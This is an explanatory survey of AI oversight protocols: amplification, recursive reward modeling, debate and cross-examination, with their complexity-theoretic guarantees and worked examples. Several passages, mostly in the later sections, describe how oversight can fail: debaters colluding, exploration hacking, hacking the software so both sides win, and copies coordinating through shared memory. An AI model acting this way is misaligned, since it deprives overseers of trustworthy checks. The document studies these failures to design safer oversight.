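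The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful when the same model answers every question. The same average error rate of 0.1% could arise if 10% of the nodes were wrong in 1% of trees and the other 99% of trees had no errors. Checking 50 random nodes in a bad tree would then find an error 99.5% of the time.

Shared errors make the obvious remedy, a majority vote, unreliable. If three answerers handled each node and made independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong at any given node about three times in a million, and the whole tree would be right 99.7% of the time. But three copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people, which helps to the extent that the mistakes differ.

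Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy slip from layer to layer in the locker puzzle. The model was always a little less accurate than the combination of expert and model that it was imitating. That combination was slightly less accurate than the model was on questions one layer down, because it needed several correct replies at once. The model still learned the puzzle, but following up to 63 notes takes only about five rounds of halving, so the experiments don't show what would happen in a much deeper tree. They also don't show what would happen with an expert who makes mistakes.

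### How far recursion could reach

Complexity results show which questions the schemes could answer if everything worked perfectly, without such errors. Irving and colleagues rely on the tree having polynomial depth when they match amplification to PSPACE. With three subquestions per question and 300 layers, the tree has about 10¹⁴³ leaves, but a computer that works through it one branch at a time only has to store a path of 300 steps.

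Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modeling to logical formulas. Ordinary reward modeling resembles "there is an x that passes the test", where the agent proposes x and the user tests it. With one helper, the formula becomes "there is an x such that for every y, the test succeeds", where y is the helper's response to x. Each further level adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every". Mathematicians can write practically every statement they care about with finitely many alternations, which Leike and colleagues take as a sign that the scheme could cover a very wide range of tasks.

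Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) gives proofs for both schemes. It treats the person as a polynomial-time algorithm that can consult the model. A scheme "accesses" a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has some strategy under which any optimally trained model gives correct answers. All the results are lower bounds, so the schemes might also access larger classes.

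In the proof for amplification, the person simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time. Each question contains the machine's entire memory. The person carries out one step, puts the updated memory into a new question for the model, and returns the model's answer. A problem in PSPACE needs only polynomial memory, so every question is short enough for the person to read. Each question has a single subquestion, so the tree is a chain as long as the computation, which may take exponentially many steps.

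To cover recursive reward modeling, Hubinger has the person work out an answer with the model's help and reward the agent according to how close its answer is to the person's. The agent gets the highest reward by giving exactly the person's answer, so the optimal agent is the same as in amplification.

His follow-up post, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raises both results from PSPACE to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH", an idealised form of amplification in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. In the weak version, the person and the copies can exchange only ordinary text short enough for a person to handle.

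An exponential-time computation may use too much memory to fit into a question, so in the new strategy the person asks about one small piece at a time. To find out what the machine was doing at step i, the person asks the model three questions about step i − 1: what state the machine was in and which symbol it was reading, which symbol was to the left, and which symbol was to the right. The person uses similar questions to track the other cells of the tape. The person needs no help with step 0 because the starting position is known.

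Every question in this strategy is short, since even 2³⁰⁰ has only 91 digits. But each layer of the tree goes back one step in time, so a question about step 2³⁰⁰ has 2³⁰⁰ layers below it, far more than the polynomial depth that Irving and colleagues allow.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) use a similar construction in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, which studies a language model with limited context that can call itself on a subtask in a fresh context and get back only the answer. They prove that such a model can solve problems that take time exponential in its context length. Their proof also labels each question with a time step and a tape position, and the recursion may also be exponentially deep. Unless the system stores earlier answers, it may have to recompute them many times. Unlike a model trained by amplification, this one still splits problems into subtasks when deployed.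 The theorem is about what the model can compute and gives no protection against wrong answers from its calls.

In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, one reader objected that the proofs describe optimal models, which nobody can build because no physical machine can solve such hard problems at scale. A safety argument that considers only optimal models would then not apply to the models people will actually train.

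Hubinger agreed that arguments about optimal models do not necessarily carry over to real ones. He did not think this counted against the schemes, only that researchers also need to find guarantees that hold away from the optimum. Another commenter compared the proofs to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, which give some reason to trust an algorithm even though their assumptions never hold in practice. The same commenter found Hubinger's proofs less compelling than the one for debate, because nobody expects amplification to work by simulating a Turing machine step by step.

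The objection is serious for oversight because these proofs assume an optimal model that is right about every question, and a real model can have an average training error close to zero and still be wrong about a few. In a chain of 10,000 steps with a 0.1% chance of error at each, every step is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. The chains in Hubinger's proofs can be exponentially long, so the results would hold only if the error rate were exponentially small or something corrected the errors.

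## Debate as a proof with an opponent

One wrong answer breaks the inductive argument behind amplification, and random audits will rarely find that answer. Debate adds a second AI system that wins by finding it.

Both systems state an answer and argue in turns, and then the judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues suggest telling human judges to choose whichever system said "the most useful true thing".

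In their example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may already have felt sure several times, but the debate continues until one side has no reply it expects to change the judge's mind.

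Neither side lists everything that matters about Alaska and Bali. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bali was enough to refute Alaska. A debate therefore follows one path through the tree of possible arguments. The whole tree justifies the answer, but a single path is good evidence about the tree if both sides choose their moves well.

### From one statement to polynomially many

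If a polynomial-time algorithm replaces the judge and the debaters have unlimited computing power, the questions that the judge can settle depend on the number of statements:

- With no statements, debate covers P, and with one it covers NP. For example, Alice names a trip and the judge checks that it meets a list of requirements.
- With two, the judge can settle whether some trip is at least as good as all the others. Alice names a trip, and Bob tries to name a better one. In logical form, there is an x such that for every y, the judge prefers x or finds them equal.
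- Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". The classes for fixed numbers of statements make up the polynomial hierarchy.
- If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE.

The last result is known as DEBATE = PSPACE. One half of it is that debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, because a program can explore the possible debates one at a time, as it can with lines of play in Go.

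*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) sketches how to turn any computation with polynomial memory into a debate. Suppose Alice claims that a program will answer "yes" after 2³⁰⁰ steps. She states what the memory contains halfway through, and Bob says which half of the computation is wrong. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 300 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out. Polynomially many rounds are always enough, because a program with polynomial memory either stops within exponentially many steps or repeats itself forever.

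Theorists knew this result long before anyone applied it to AI. *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* (Feigenbaum, 1998) credits it to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer, who in 1981 studied two players with unlimited computing power arguing before a polynomial-time referee.

### Six halvings to a false leaf

Alice's count of the primes up to 64 works the same way. She falsely claims that there are 19. In each round, she splits the disputed range in half and states a count for each half, with the two adding up to the disputed count. Bob then picks a half whose count is wrong.

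| Round | Disputed claim | Lower half | Upper half | Bob's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19 primes in 1–64 | 11 in 1–32 | 8 in 33–64 | Upper |
| 2 | 8 in 33–64 | 4 in 33–48 | 4 in 49–64 | Upper |
| 3 | 4 in 49–64 | 2 in 49–56 | 2 in 57–64 | Lower |
| 4 | 2 in 49–56 | 1 in 49–52 | 1 in 53–56 | Lower |
| 5 | 1 in 49–52 | 0 in 49–50 | 1 in 51–52 | Upper |
| 6 | 1 in 51–52 | 1 at 51 | 0 at 52 | Lower |

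The judge checks that each pair of figures adds up, then tests 51, finds that it is 3 × 17, and rules against Alice.

Unlike the prover in a PCP, Alice doesn't have to write her tree in advance. In round 1 she could put the error in the lower half by claiming 12 primes there and 7 in the upper half, but Bob would then choose the lower half. If a total is wrong and its two parts add up to it, at least one part must be wrong. If Alice opens with 18 and answers correctly throughout, every path leads to a number that she has classified correctly, so Bob cannot win.

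A verifier that picked checks at random had to run 115 of the 127 checks to have a 90% chance of catching Alice. With Bob's help, the judge always catches her with six additions and one primality test. For the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, the judge needs 300 additions and one primality test.

The saving comes from what Bob knows. If he chose halves by flipping a coin, he would reach 51 in one debate out of 64 on average. To choose reliably in the first round of a debate about the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, he has to know how many primes there are up to 2²⁹⁹, or at least which of Alice's two figures is wrong.

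The judge can do even less work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a debate that the judge can decide correctly after reading on the order of log n bits of the input and transcript, where n is the length of the input. They estimate this at about 20 bits for a million-bit input.

### An opponent in place of polynomials

The single-prover protocol for PSPACE needs polynomials because the verifier doesn't know where the lie is. The verifier evaluates these polynomials at points such as x = 7 and y = 40, although the original variables can only be 0 or 1. Human judgment can't be extended to such values in the same way, since a lawyer can say whether a contract meets a condition but not what follows if the condition has the value 7.

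With Bob's help, the judge needs only ordinary questions. Suppose Alice claims that a lawyer would approve all four versions of a contract with two optional clauses, but the lawyer would reject the version with neither clause. Bob disputes her claim about the two versions without the first clause, and then about the one that also lacks the second. The lawyer reads that version and rejects it. The proof of DEBATE = PSPACE relativises for the same reason. The debate narrows the dispute to one question for the oracle, and the proof holds however the oracle arrives at its answers.

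Bob also overcomes the limit on single provers in the example of the contract with one bad clause among 1,000. He names the bad clause, and the lawyer reads only that clause.

Earlier work on games with a referee shows that the rules matter a great deal. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995) combines an opponent with random checks. The debaters encode their statements much as a PCP prover does, so the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE by reading a constant number of randomly chosen bits. But the encoding requires the judge's decision to be written as a formula, which brings back the difficulty with human judgement.

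In the refereed games of Feige and Kilian (1997), the referee talks to each player privately. Feigenbaum reports that such games cover PSPACE with one round and EXP with polynomially many. Debates in which both sides hear everything can't go beyond PSPACE, so private messages add power to long games. *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers* notes that Feige and Kilian's proof for EXP uses arithmetisation, so, unlike the proof for debate, it doesn't carry over to a human judge.

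Related work on delegating computations to two rival provers has led to practical uses. For example, *Proofs of Proof-of-Stake with Sublinear Complexity* (2022) describes a blockchain protocol in which a verifier uses binary search to find the first point where two provers' records differ.

In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) apply the idea to choosing the more accurate of two machine learning models. The models might predict how proteins interact, where checking a prediction requires an expensive experiment. Two provers each report what they claim are the correct values. If they disagree, the learner tests one disputed value and from then on believes the prover who got it right. The learner needs only one experiment, whereas comparable precision with a single prover would require experiments on almost all possible inputs. Their definition assumes that one prover is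 honest, though they suggest that the protocols often also work when both are selfish and have opposite goals.

### What debate guarantees

For every yes-or-no question in PSPACE, there is a debate that the side with the right answer can win whatever the other side does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calls honesty a dominant strategy in debates with this property. The guarantee holds for every possible lie by Alice, with no chance of error. But the judge reaches the right answer only if Bob is able and willing to refute the lie and the judge decides the last step correctly.

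If both debaters lie, the judge may learn nothing. The rules allow them to give the same answer, and if both say 19, neither has a reason to mention 51. If Alice says 19 and Bob says 20, Bob can still lead the judge to 51 and win, even though his answer is further from the truth. The theorem avoids this second problem by using yes-or-no questions such as "Are there exactly 19?", where refuting "yes" proves "no".

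If Alice and Bob collude, the transcript can look flawless. Suppose Bob disputes Alice's figure for 1–32, which is correct. Five rounds later, the judge tests a number that she has classified correctly and accepts her answer of 19. The main safeguard is that Bob loses the debate by doing this. Trading favours over many debates doesn't help either, since one side's gain is always the other's loss. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters if both act honestly, but the debaters could then agree on lies that sound consistent. A very capable system might also hack the software so that both sides win.

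Bob may also have goals besides winning. UK AISI warns of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training never reinforces them. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. UK AISI does not yet know how to rule this out reliably.

If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may tell lies that he cannot refute. If Bob picks the correct half 99% of the time and a single mistake loses him the debate, he catches Alice in 94% of six-round debates but only 5% of 300-round debates. A weak honest debater can also lose. If Alice correctly answers 18 but wrongly splits it into 12 and 6, Bob can refute one of these figures, and the judge will reject the correct total.

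Irving and colleagues therefore propose training one model to play both sides. Each side could also see the other's earlier internal activations, which would make deliberate lies easy to notice, though not necessarily easy to refute. If going first or second gives an advantage, the two sides could debate twice and swap places, or make their statements at the same time. Even equally strong sides lack the unlimited computing power that the theorem assumes. Later protocols replace this assumption with more realistic ones.

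### Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie

Irving and colleagues hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because a liar has to defend every part of an argument while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. They tested this informally with a game in which two players see a photo of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. The players describe the photo, and each may reveal one pixel. In their example, an honest player points to the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player then asks why there is no green just above or below it. The researchers found lying extremely difficult when the players knew how to play, and a small test with images of handwritten digits also favoured honesty.

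They give several other reasons for optimism:

- Nobody has to lie. Unlike lawyers, the debaters choose which answer to defend, and both can choose the true one.
- A debater can admit ignorance, as long as it can show that the question is too hard to settle within the debate.
- Debate can use self-play, which had already produced very strong players of Go and chess. Each side always faces an opponent of about its own level, so the task gets harder as both improve.

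Whether a debater is lying or merely wrong may also matter. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) supports the hope that liars are at a disadvantage, but it points out that a debater who sincerely believes a false answer could defend it as effectively as an opponent defends the truth.

Self-play could cycle between honesty and lying. Both debaters might learn to be honest and then, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One debater could then win for a while by lying.

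Irving and colleagues also have doubts about human judges. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and a debate may rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge does not. The PSPACE result suggests that debate works above some level of judging ability, but whether people are above that level is an empirical question. Possible remedies include using panels of judges, giving more weight to better judges, training judges, and restricting debate to questions that people judge well. UK AISI expects judges' random mistakes to cancel out during training, so it worries mainly about systematic ones.

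The judge may not understand the subject either. Someone who has never heard of functors can still see that a conclusion about them follows from three agreed premises. But it is unclear whether people can judge steps this way reliably through a long debate, or whether a debater could slip in a step that only looks logical. Halving also works best when the parts combine by a simple operation, as the prime counts do by addition. Many judgements depend on weighing different kinds of evidence, and nobody knows whether following one line of argument is enough to settle them.

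Simulations with random events are also a problem for debate. If Alice claims that 300 coin flips all came up heads, Bob cannot point to a wrong step, because heads is a plausible result for any one flip. Irving and colleagues know of no natural debate protocol for such cases. The theorem still holds if the random numbers are fixed in advance, but they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

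Human time is also scarce, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. They argue that this model can be weaker than the debaters because judging is easier than debating. The result in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a reason for caution about using a weaker model as the judge.

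### Debate and amplification

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. Debate corresponds to the definition of PSPACE in terms of adversarial games of polynomial length, and amplification to the definition in terms of recursion of polynomial depth. The answerer in amplification is like Alice, and the checker is like the judge. The questioner differs from Bob in that it learns to imitate the subquestions people ask, whereas Bob learns to make whatever move will beat Alice.

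Debates can be much shorter than the corresponding amplification trees. Suppose there are 1,024 possible holiday destinations and the judge can compare any two. In a debate, Alice names the best one and Bob tries to name a better one, so two statements are enough. Amplification has to find the best one through 1,023 comparisons in ten layers. The advantage is smaller for statistical questions, such as the average of a large data set, because the natural debate, like amplification, has to keep halving the data.

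Training the questioner against the answerer would remove the advantage. In the count of primes from 33 to 64, imitation left the mistake about 51 uncorrected. A questioner rewarded for exposing inconsistencies would learn to keep asking about smaller ranges until it reached 51. Conversely, training debaters on statements written by people would make debate more like amplification.

Debate would still get one verdict for the whole game, while amplification would get feedback at every step, but Irving and colleagues think developers could adjust this too. Like Bob, an adversarial questioner would then need to know, or be able to work out, where to look before it could ask the question that exposes a lie.

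## Cross-examination and answers fixed in advance

Bob may know exactly what is wrong with Alice's argument and still lose the debate if she can change what her words mean. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues reported this problem in *Writeup* (2020), which describes debates between people at OpenAI. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question, the other a wrong one, and a judge who found the physics confusing had to choose. The researchers wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. In early debates without much structure, even smart and motivated judges who spent about an hour could not reliably choose the right answer.

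One question was about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub need not overflow, because the air no longer takes up room below the surface. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the iceberg doesn't displace more. The debater can defend whichever step the opponent attacks by choosing the meaning that makes that step true.

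The opponent can ask what "the iceberg" means or explain the switch to the judge, but each statement has a limit of 250 characters, and in practice this did not work reliably. The judge also cannot rule against debaters just for being vague, because the limit forces honest debaters to be vague too.

Barnes and colleagues connect this problem to the PSPACE limit on debate. In the debate about a program that runs for 2³⁰⁰ steps, Alice states what the memory contains halfway through. If the memory has 2³⁰⁰ bits, she can only describe it loosely. After two rounds, her descriptions of the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch may all be loose. Many versions of the middle might fit the start and many others might fit the end, even if no version fits both. Bob can't tell which half to attack because Alice hasn't committed to one version of the middle.

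### Questioning a saved copy

Their remedy is cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which knows nothing that happened after the statement and so does not know which part of the argument is in dispute. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same word for a protocol in which one debater carries out a computation and the other checks a single step.)

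Questions and answers can each be up to 200 characters long. Bob may ask a moderate number of questions, such as ten, and choose which exchange to show the judge, who doesn't read the others.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the method with a count of primes, an example that also works with two copies. Alice claims that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. In fact there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). If Bob disputes the second figure, Alice can say that "between" includes 5, which gives her 5 and 7. If he disputes the addition, she can say that "between" excludes 5, so she counts no number twice.

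Bob instead questions two copies that the system saved just after she made the claim:

- He asks the first copy which two primes lie between 5 and 10. It answers "5 and 7".
- He asks the second copy whether any number belongs to both ranges. It answers "no".

Each answer supports the step Bob asked about, but the two answers contradict each other, since 5 is also one of the three primes up to 5. Bob shows both answers to the judge. If the second copy had admitted that 5 belongs to both ranges, Bob would have used that answer to attack the addition.

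Answering at random does not help Alice either. If Bob asks ten copies of her whether "between" includes 5 and each tosses a coin, the chance that they all agree is 1 in 512. If they disagree, Bob can show the judge both a "yes" and a "no".

### Answers as entries in a table

Each copy's answer can't depend on what Bob asks the other copies, just as when an auditor questions fresh copies of a frozen model. The answers therefore amount to a table written in advance. When Bob asks a question, he looks up one entry, much as a PCP verifier reads one position in a finished proof.

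A live prover can pass the linearity test by adding its first two answers to get the third. Giving the third question to a separate copy of the prover prevents this, because that copy does not know which two answers to add.

The entries may still contradict each other, as the two answers about primes do, but the contradictions are now in fixed places where Bob can look for them. If the copies answer at random, each entry is a set of probabilities instead of a single answer, and Bob can repeat a question to find the more likely answer.

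### Two provers in separate rooms

Separating two provers has a similar effect. In 1988, Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson introduced proofs with several provers who cannot communicate while the verifier questions them. Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser's *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* compares the provers to two suspects in a bank robbery. Innocent suspects can convince the police more easily from separate rooms, because their stories will match even though they can't confer.

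Fortnow and colleagues proved that isolated provers can prove exactly the same problems as a proof string fixed in advance, from which a randomised polynomial-time verifier reads a few places. The string that replaces the provers lists what each would answer after every possible sequence of questions. It may be exponentially long, but the verifier reads only the entries it needs. If such a string could fool the verifier, cheating provers could also fool it by giving the answers listed there, so replacing the provers with a string doesn't make cheating easier.

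Babai, Fortnow and Lund's *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* shows how two provers can replace a proof string. The verifier asks Alice for every entry it wants to read, then puts one of these questions, chosen at random, to a second prover, Carol, in another room. Carol gets only one question, so her possible answers form a table with one entry per question.

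If the claim is false, Carol's table would almost certainly fail the verifier's check, so Alice has to depart from it somewhere. With 20 questions, the verifier then finds a mismatch at least 5% of the time. Over 100 rounds, the chance that the verifier finds no mismatch is at most about 0.6%, even if the provers talk to each other between rounds.

Asking everything at once is riskier. In an earlier version of their paper, Fortnow and colleagues assumed that parallel runs of such a protocol would be independent, as they are with one prover, but they later found that this was false.

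Babai and colleagues also proved that MIP, the class of problems with multi-prover interactive proofs, equals NEXP. MIP is no larger than NEXP because a machine with exponential time can guess the provers' answers and try every outcome of the verifier's coin flips. To show that MIP contains all of NEXP, they rewrote the problem using polynomials, as in the protocol for one prover, and added a test that the string is close to a multilinear polynomial, one in which no variable has an exponent above 1.

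A single prover who can adapt her answers can handle only problems in PSPACE. Babai and colleagues attribute the apparently huge increase in power with a fixed proof string to the fact that the string can't adapt. Their result also gave the first efficient proof systems for problems that provably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

### A solution too long to write out

Cross-examination takes debate from PSPACE to NEXP too. Suppose a one-page program describes a logical formula with 2³⁰⁰ yes/no variables and a vast number of clauses, each involving three of them. Alice claims that the formula has a satisfying assignment, a choice of values that makes every clause true. She could never write it out, but she can debate it:

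1. Alice makes her claim, and the system saves a copy of her.
2. Bob works out what the copy would answer if he asked for the value of each variable. Together, these answers form a complete assignment.
3. If the formula has no satisfying assignment, this one must violate at least one clause. Bob names such a clause.
4. Bob asks three fresh copies for one value each and shows the judge the answers. The judge uses the program to look up the clause and sees that it fails.

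If the formula has a satisfying assignment, an honest Alice chooses one at the start and answers every question from it, so Bob has no violated clause to name. The judge reads only three values, and each question is short because a variable's number has at most 91 digits.

A lying Alice might make her copies answer at random. Bob then considers the assignment that gives each variable its more likely answer, which also violates some clause. Each of the three answers he needs comes up at least half the time. If he can ask for each value ten times, he gets all three with probability at least 99.7%.

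Theorists had studied similar games before. Babai and colleagues credit Simon and Orponen with a game for NEXP in which an oracle fixed in advance defends a claim against an opponent who chooses what to ask. *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes* (Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor, 1995) studied players who forget earlier parts of a game, much as a saved copy has no record of what happened later. Feigenbaum reports that such games cover exactly NEXP if only the player defending the claim is forgetful. If only the challenger is forgetful, they cover coNEXP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have exponentially long proofs.

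This puts debate with cross-examination above amplification and recursive reward modeling in the ranking in *Weak HCH accesses EXP*.

### Collusion and human judgement

Isolated provers don't have to be rivals. Soundness holds against every pair of provers that can't communicate during a round, so Alice and Carol can agree on any strategy in advance and both lie, and the verifier will still catch them with high probability. This is true even if they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, which would make a majority vote unreliable.

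Cross-examination offers only correctness under optimal play. If Bob colludes with Alice, he can name a clause that her assignment satisfies, and the judge will accept her false claim. Without Bob, the judge would have to rely on random checks, which would practically never find a single violated clause among so many. (Rewinding a single prover to a saved state also prevents it from adapting its answers, but Guan and colleagues need the computation to be robust.)

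The advantage of cross-examination is that its proof relativises, meaning that it still holds when all parties can query an oracle. Suppose Alice claims that she can seat 2³⁰⁰ guests so that the host would approve of every pair of neighbours. Bob names two neighbouring seats, and two copies of Alice state who sits there. The host, who acts as the oracle, then judges the pair, so nobody has to express the host's taste as a formula.

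The proof that MIP equals NEXP does need such formulas, and no other proof could avoid the problem entirely. Fortnow and colleagues built an oracle for which isolated provers cannot prove even some fairly simple claims, such as that the oracle answers "yes" to every string of a given length. If a lawyer had to approve all 2³⁰⁰ versions of a contract with 300 optional clauses, the verifier would almost never ask about some of them. If the lawyer objected only to one of those versions, the provers could hide the objection, however many provers the verifier questioned.

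### What can go wrong

Shared memory would defeat the method. If the first copy of Alice can save a note that it counted 5 as "between 5 and 10", the second copy can read the note and adjust its answer. Guan and colleagues likewise warn that their rewinding guarantee fails if a cheating prover has external storage that the verifier does not rewind. A developer would have to cut off every such channel, including shared files and logs.

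Honest debaters may also contradict themselves by accident. If a copy gives a wrong answer to a question 1% of the time, Bob has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in ten attempts, and he can show the judge only that one. Fixing the copy's random choices would make it answer identical questions identically, but it might still make a mistake when Bob rephrases a question.

Alice could also refuse to commit to an answer, for example by saying that a question frames the issue wrongly. Barnes and colleagues hope that Bob can rephrase the question and, if she still evades it, show the judge her reply. She should then be unable to rely on the claim she refused to endorse. They still think that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat cross-examination.

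Training may also be unstable. Alice wants her copies to agree with each other, but she also wants to be unpredictable to Bob, who may be a copy of the same model. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose if they choose different moves, and they have no secret way to coordinate. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the cross-examination game has no equilibrium. In the debate about the formula, the lack of an equilibrium would hardly affect who should win, because an honest Alice does not need to be unpredictable and a lying one almost always loses. But a losing debater could keep changing strategy indefinitely during training.

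Human debaters can't be copied. Barnes and colleagues suggest going back to the earlier round whenever a debater gives an unexpected answer, fixing that answer and replaying the debate. This relies on good faith. Alternatively, each debater could have a partner who waits outside. If Alice suspects that Bob changed his meaning, his partner sees the debate only up to the original statement and answers the same question. Alice's partner then tries to tell the two answers apart, and her team wins if the guess is right. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version. One commenter pointed out that a team expecting to lose could demand this test, because a blind guess is right half the time.

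The NEXP result also assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power. An honest Alice must be able to give any of the 2³⁰⁰ values on request, always from the same satisfying assignment, and may have to solve the whole problem to find even one. Isolated provers face the same difficulty. Fortnow and colleagues did not know whether the ability to solve every problem in NEXP would be enough for the provers, who also have to settle on one particular solution.

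A trained model is a program of manageable size. If a program like that could generate the whole table, Alice could hand over the program as a short proof, and the verifier could question it without her. Babai and colleagues use their work on isolated provers to show that if circuits of polynomial size could solve every problem in EXP, then EXP would equal MA, the class in which a randomised verifier checks one short proof. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano arrive at the same class for debate. If the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, even with cross-examination. Bob's limits matter as much as Alice's, because he must work out which of her answers to ask for. If he cannot find the clause that her assignment violates, every answer he gets may look consistent.

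## A full transcript with one disputed step

If Alice has to write out every step of her work, even a debater with limited computing power can find her mistake by redoing the steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols based on this idea. A debate is doubly efficient if the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge does far less work than that. Earlier results on debate limited the judge's computing power but not the debaters'.

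The simplest version has three steps:

1. Alice writes out a computation in full, ending with her answer.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it uses. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

Many steps are mechanical, such as adding two numbers. Others depend on human judgement, such as whether a contract clause is ambiguous. For those steps, Alice writes what she predicts a person would say, and if Bob disputes a prediction, the judge asks a person. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debate therefore needs at most one human judgement, however long the transcript is.

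If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, because correct steps lead only to the correct answer. Bob can find a wrong step by doing the computation himself and looking for the first entry where his transcript differs from hers. If all her steps are correct, he loses whichever one he names. In the count of primes up to 64, Alice would write out all 127 statements in her tree, Bob would name the leaf for 51, and the judge would test that one number. Halving the range took six rounds to reach the same leaf.

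This protocol combines the two models of proof. Alice's transcript is a static certificate, because she finishes it before anyone chooses which part to examine. An opponent then chooses the part, whereas a PCP verifier would choose at random. Alice therefore doesn't need an encoding that spreads one error across the whole transcript, and the proof still works when human judgement is an oracle.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State. A few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power, and the legislators who passed the laws didn't notice. Bob acts as an equally skilled lawyer who looks for such phrases.

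### The cost to each side

Suppose the computation takes T steps and S bits of memory, and its longest question to a person has l bits. Leaving out constant factors, except where the table gives an exact number, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove these bounds:

| Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Human judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halving the computation | T log T | S log T | At most 1 |
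| Full transcript, predictable judgements | T log T | l log T | At most 1 |
| Full transcript, uncertain judgements | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

K measures how much small changes in people's judgements can change the final result.

The bounds for the honest debater apply to Alice if her answer is right and to Bob if it is wrong. When judgements are predictable, the honest debater needs only slightly more time than the computation itself. The dishonest debater loses even with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a precise version of the idea that telling the truth should be easier than lying.

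A full transcript also saves the judge time. With a million steps and 100,000 bits of memory, the judge in the halving version checks about 20 snapshots of 100,000 bits each. With a full transcript, the judge reads only what the disputed step uses. Similar protocols exist for a single prover, but the best one that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite takes time that grows with S². It also relies on the PCP theorem, so it doesn't work with an oracle.

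Alice and Bob need a human judgement at many steps, but they only predict it, using what they learned in pretraining and earlier debates. During training, developers pay only for the questions that the judge puts to real people. Once the models are in use, they continue to debate without any person taking part. The user trusts Alice's output unless Bob objects, so if Bob doesn't point out a mistake, nobody else will catch it.

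### A review of caffeine studies

Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher gives Alice a plan:

1. Search for studies of caffeine and learning in college students.
2. Leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, and keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks.
3. Combine the results using a standard statistical model.
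4. Look for reasons why the studies differ.

Alice carries out the plan and records everything relevant, including the passages that justify each decision about a study. If she leaves out a large trial because of an alleged flaw, Bob can dispute that decision, and a person then reads the evidence on that one trial. If Bob disputes the statistics instead, the judge checks one step of the calculation and needs no human opinion.

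The protocol checks whether Alice followed the plan, but the plan may be bad. Even with a good plan, Bob can object to a missing study only if the instructions make Alice commit to a complete list, because otherwise the omission doesn't make any step in her transcript wrong.

In another version, the researcher asks only the question, and Alice has to propose a plan, justify it and carry it out. Her plan and justification serve as a witness, a proposed solution that a checker can verify. The instructions now begin with checking every part of the plan, so Bob can dispute that too. This extends the protocol to problems in NP or, if judgements are uncertain but the result is stable enough, in MA. Barnes and Christiano had given MA as the limit for debaters that run in polynomial time. The protocol's time bounds assume the honest debater already has a witness, so they exclude the work of finding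 one.

### When people disagree

Reviewers may disagree about whether a study has a clear flaw, so neither "yes" nor "no" is simply right. In the version for uncertain judgements, Alice instead states how likely a person is to say "yes". Each step of the computation then takes one round:

1. Alice states a probability, such as 75% that a person would see a clear flaw.
2. A copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice.
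3. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is at most 0.75, the transcript records "yes".
4. Bob accepts the round, or he stops the debate and challenges it.

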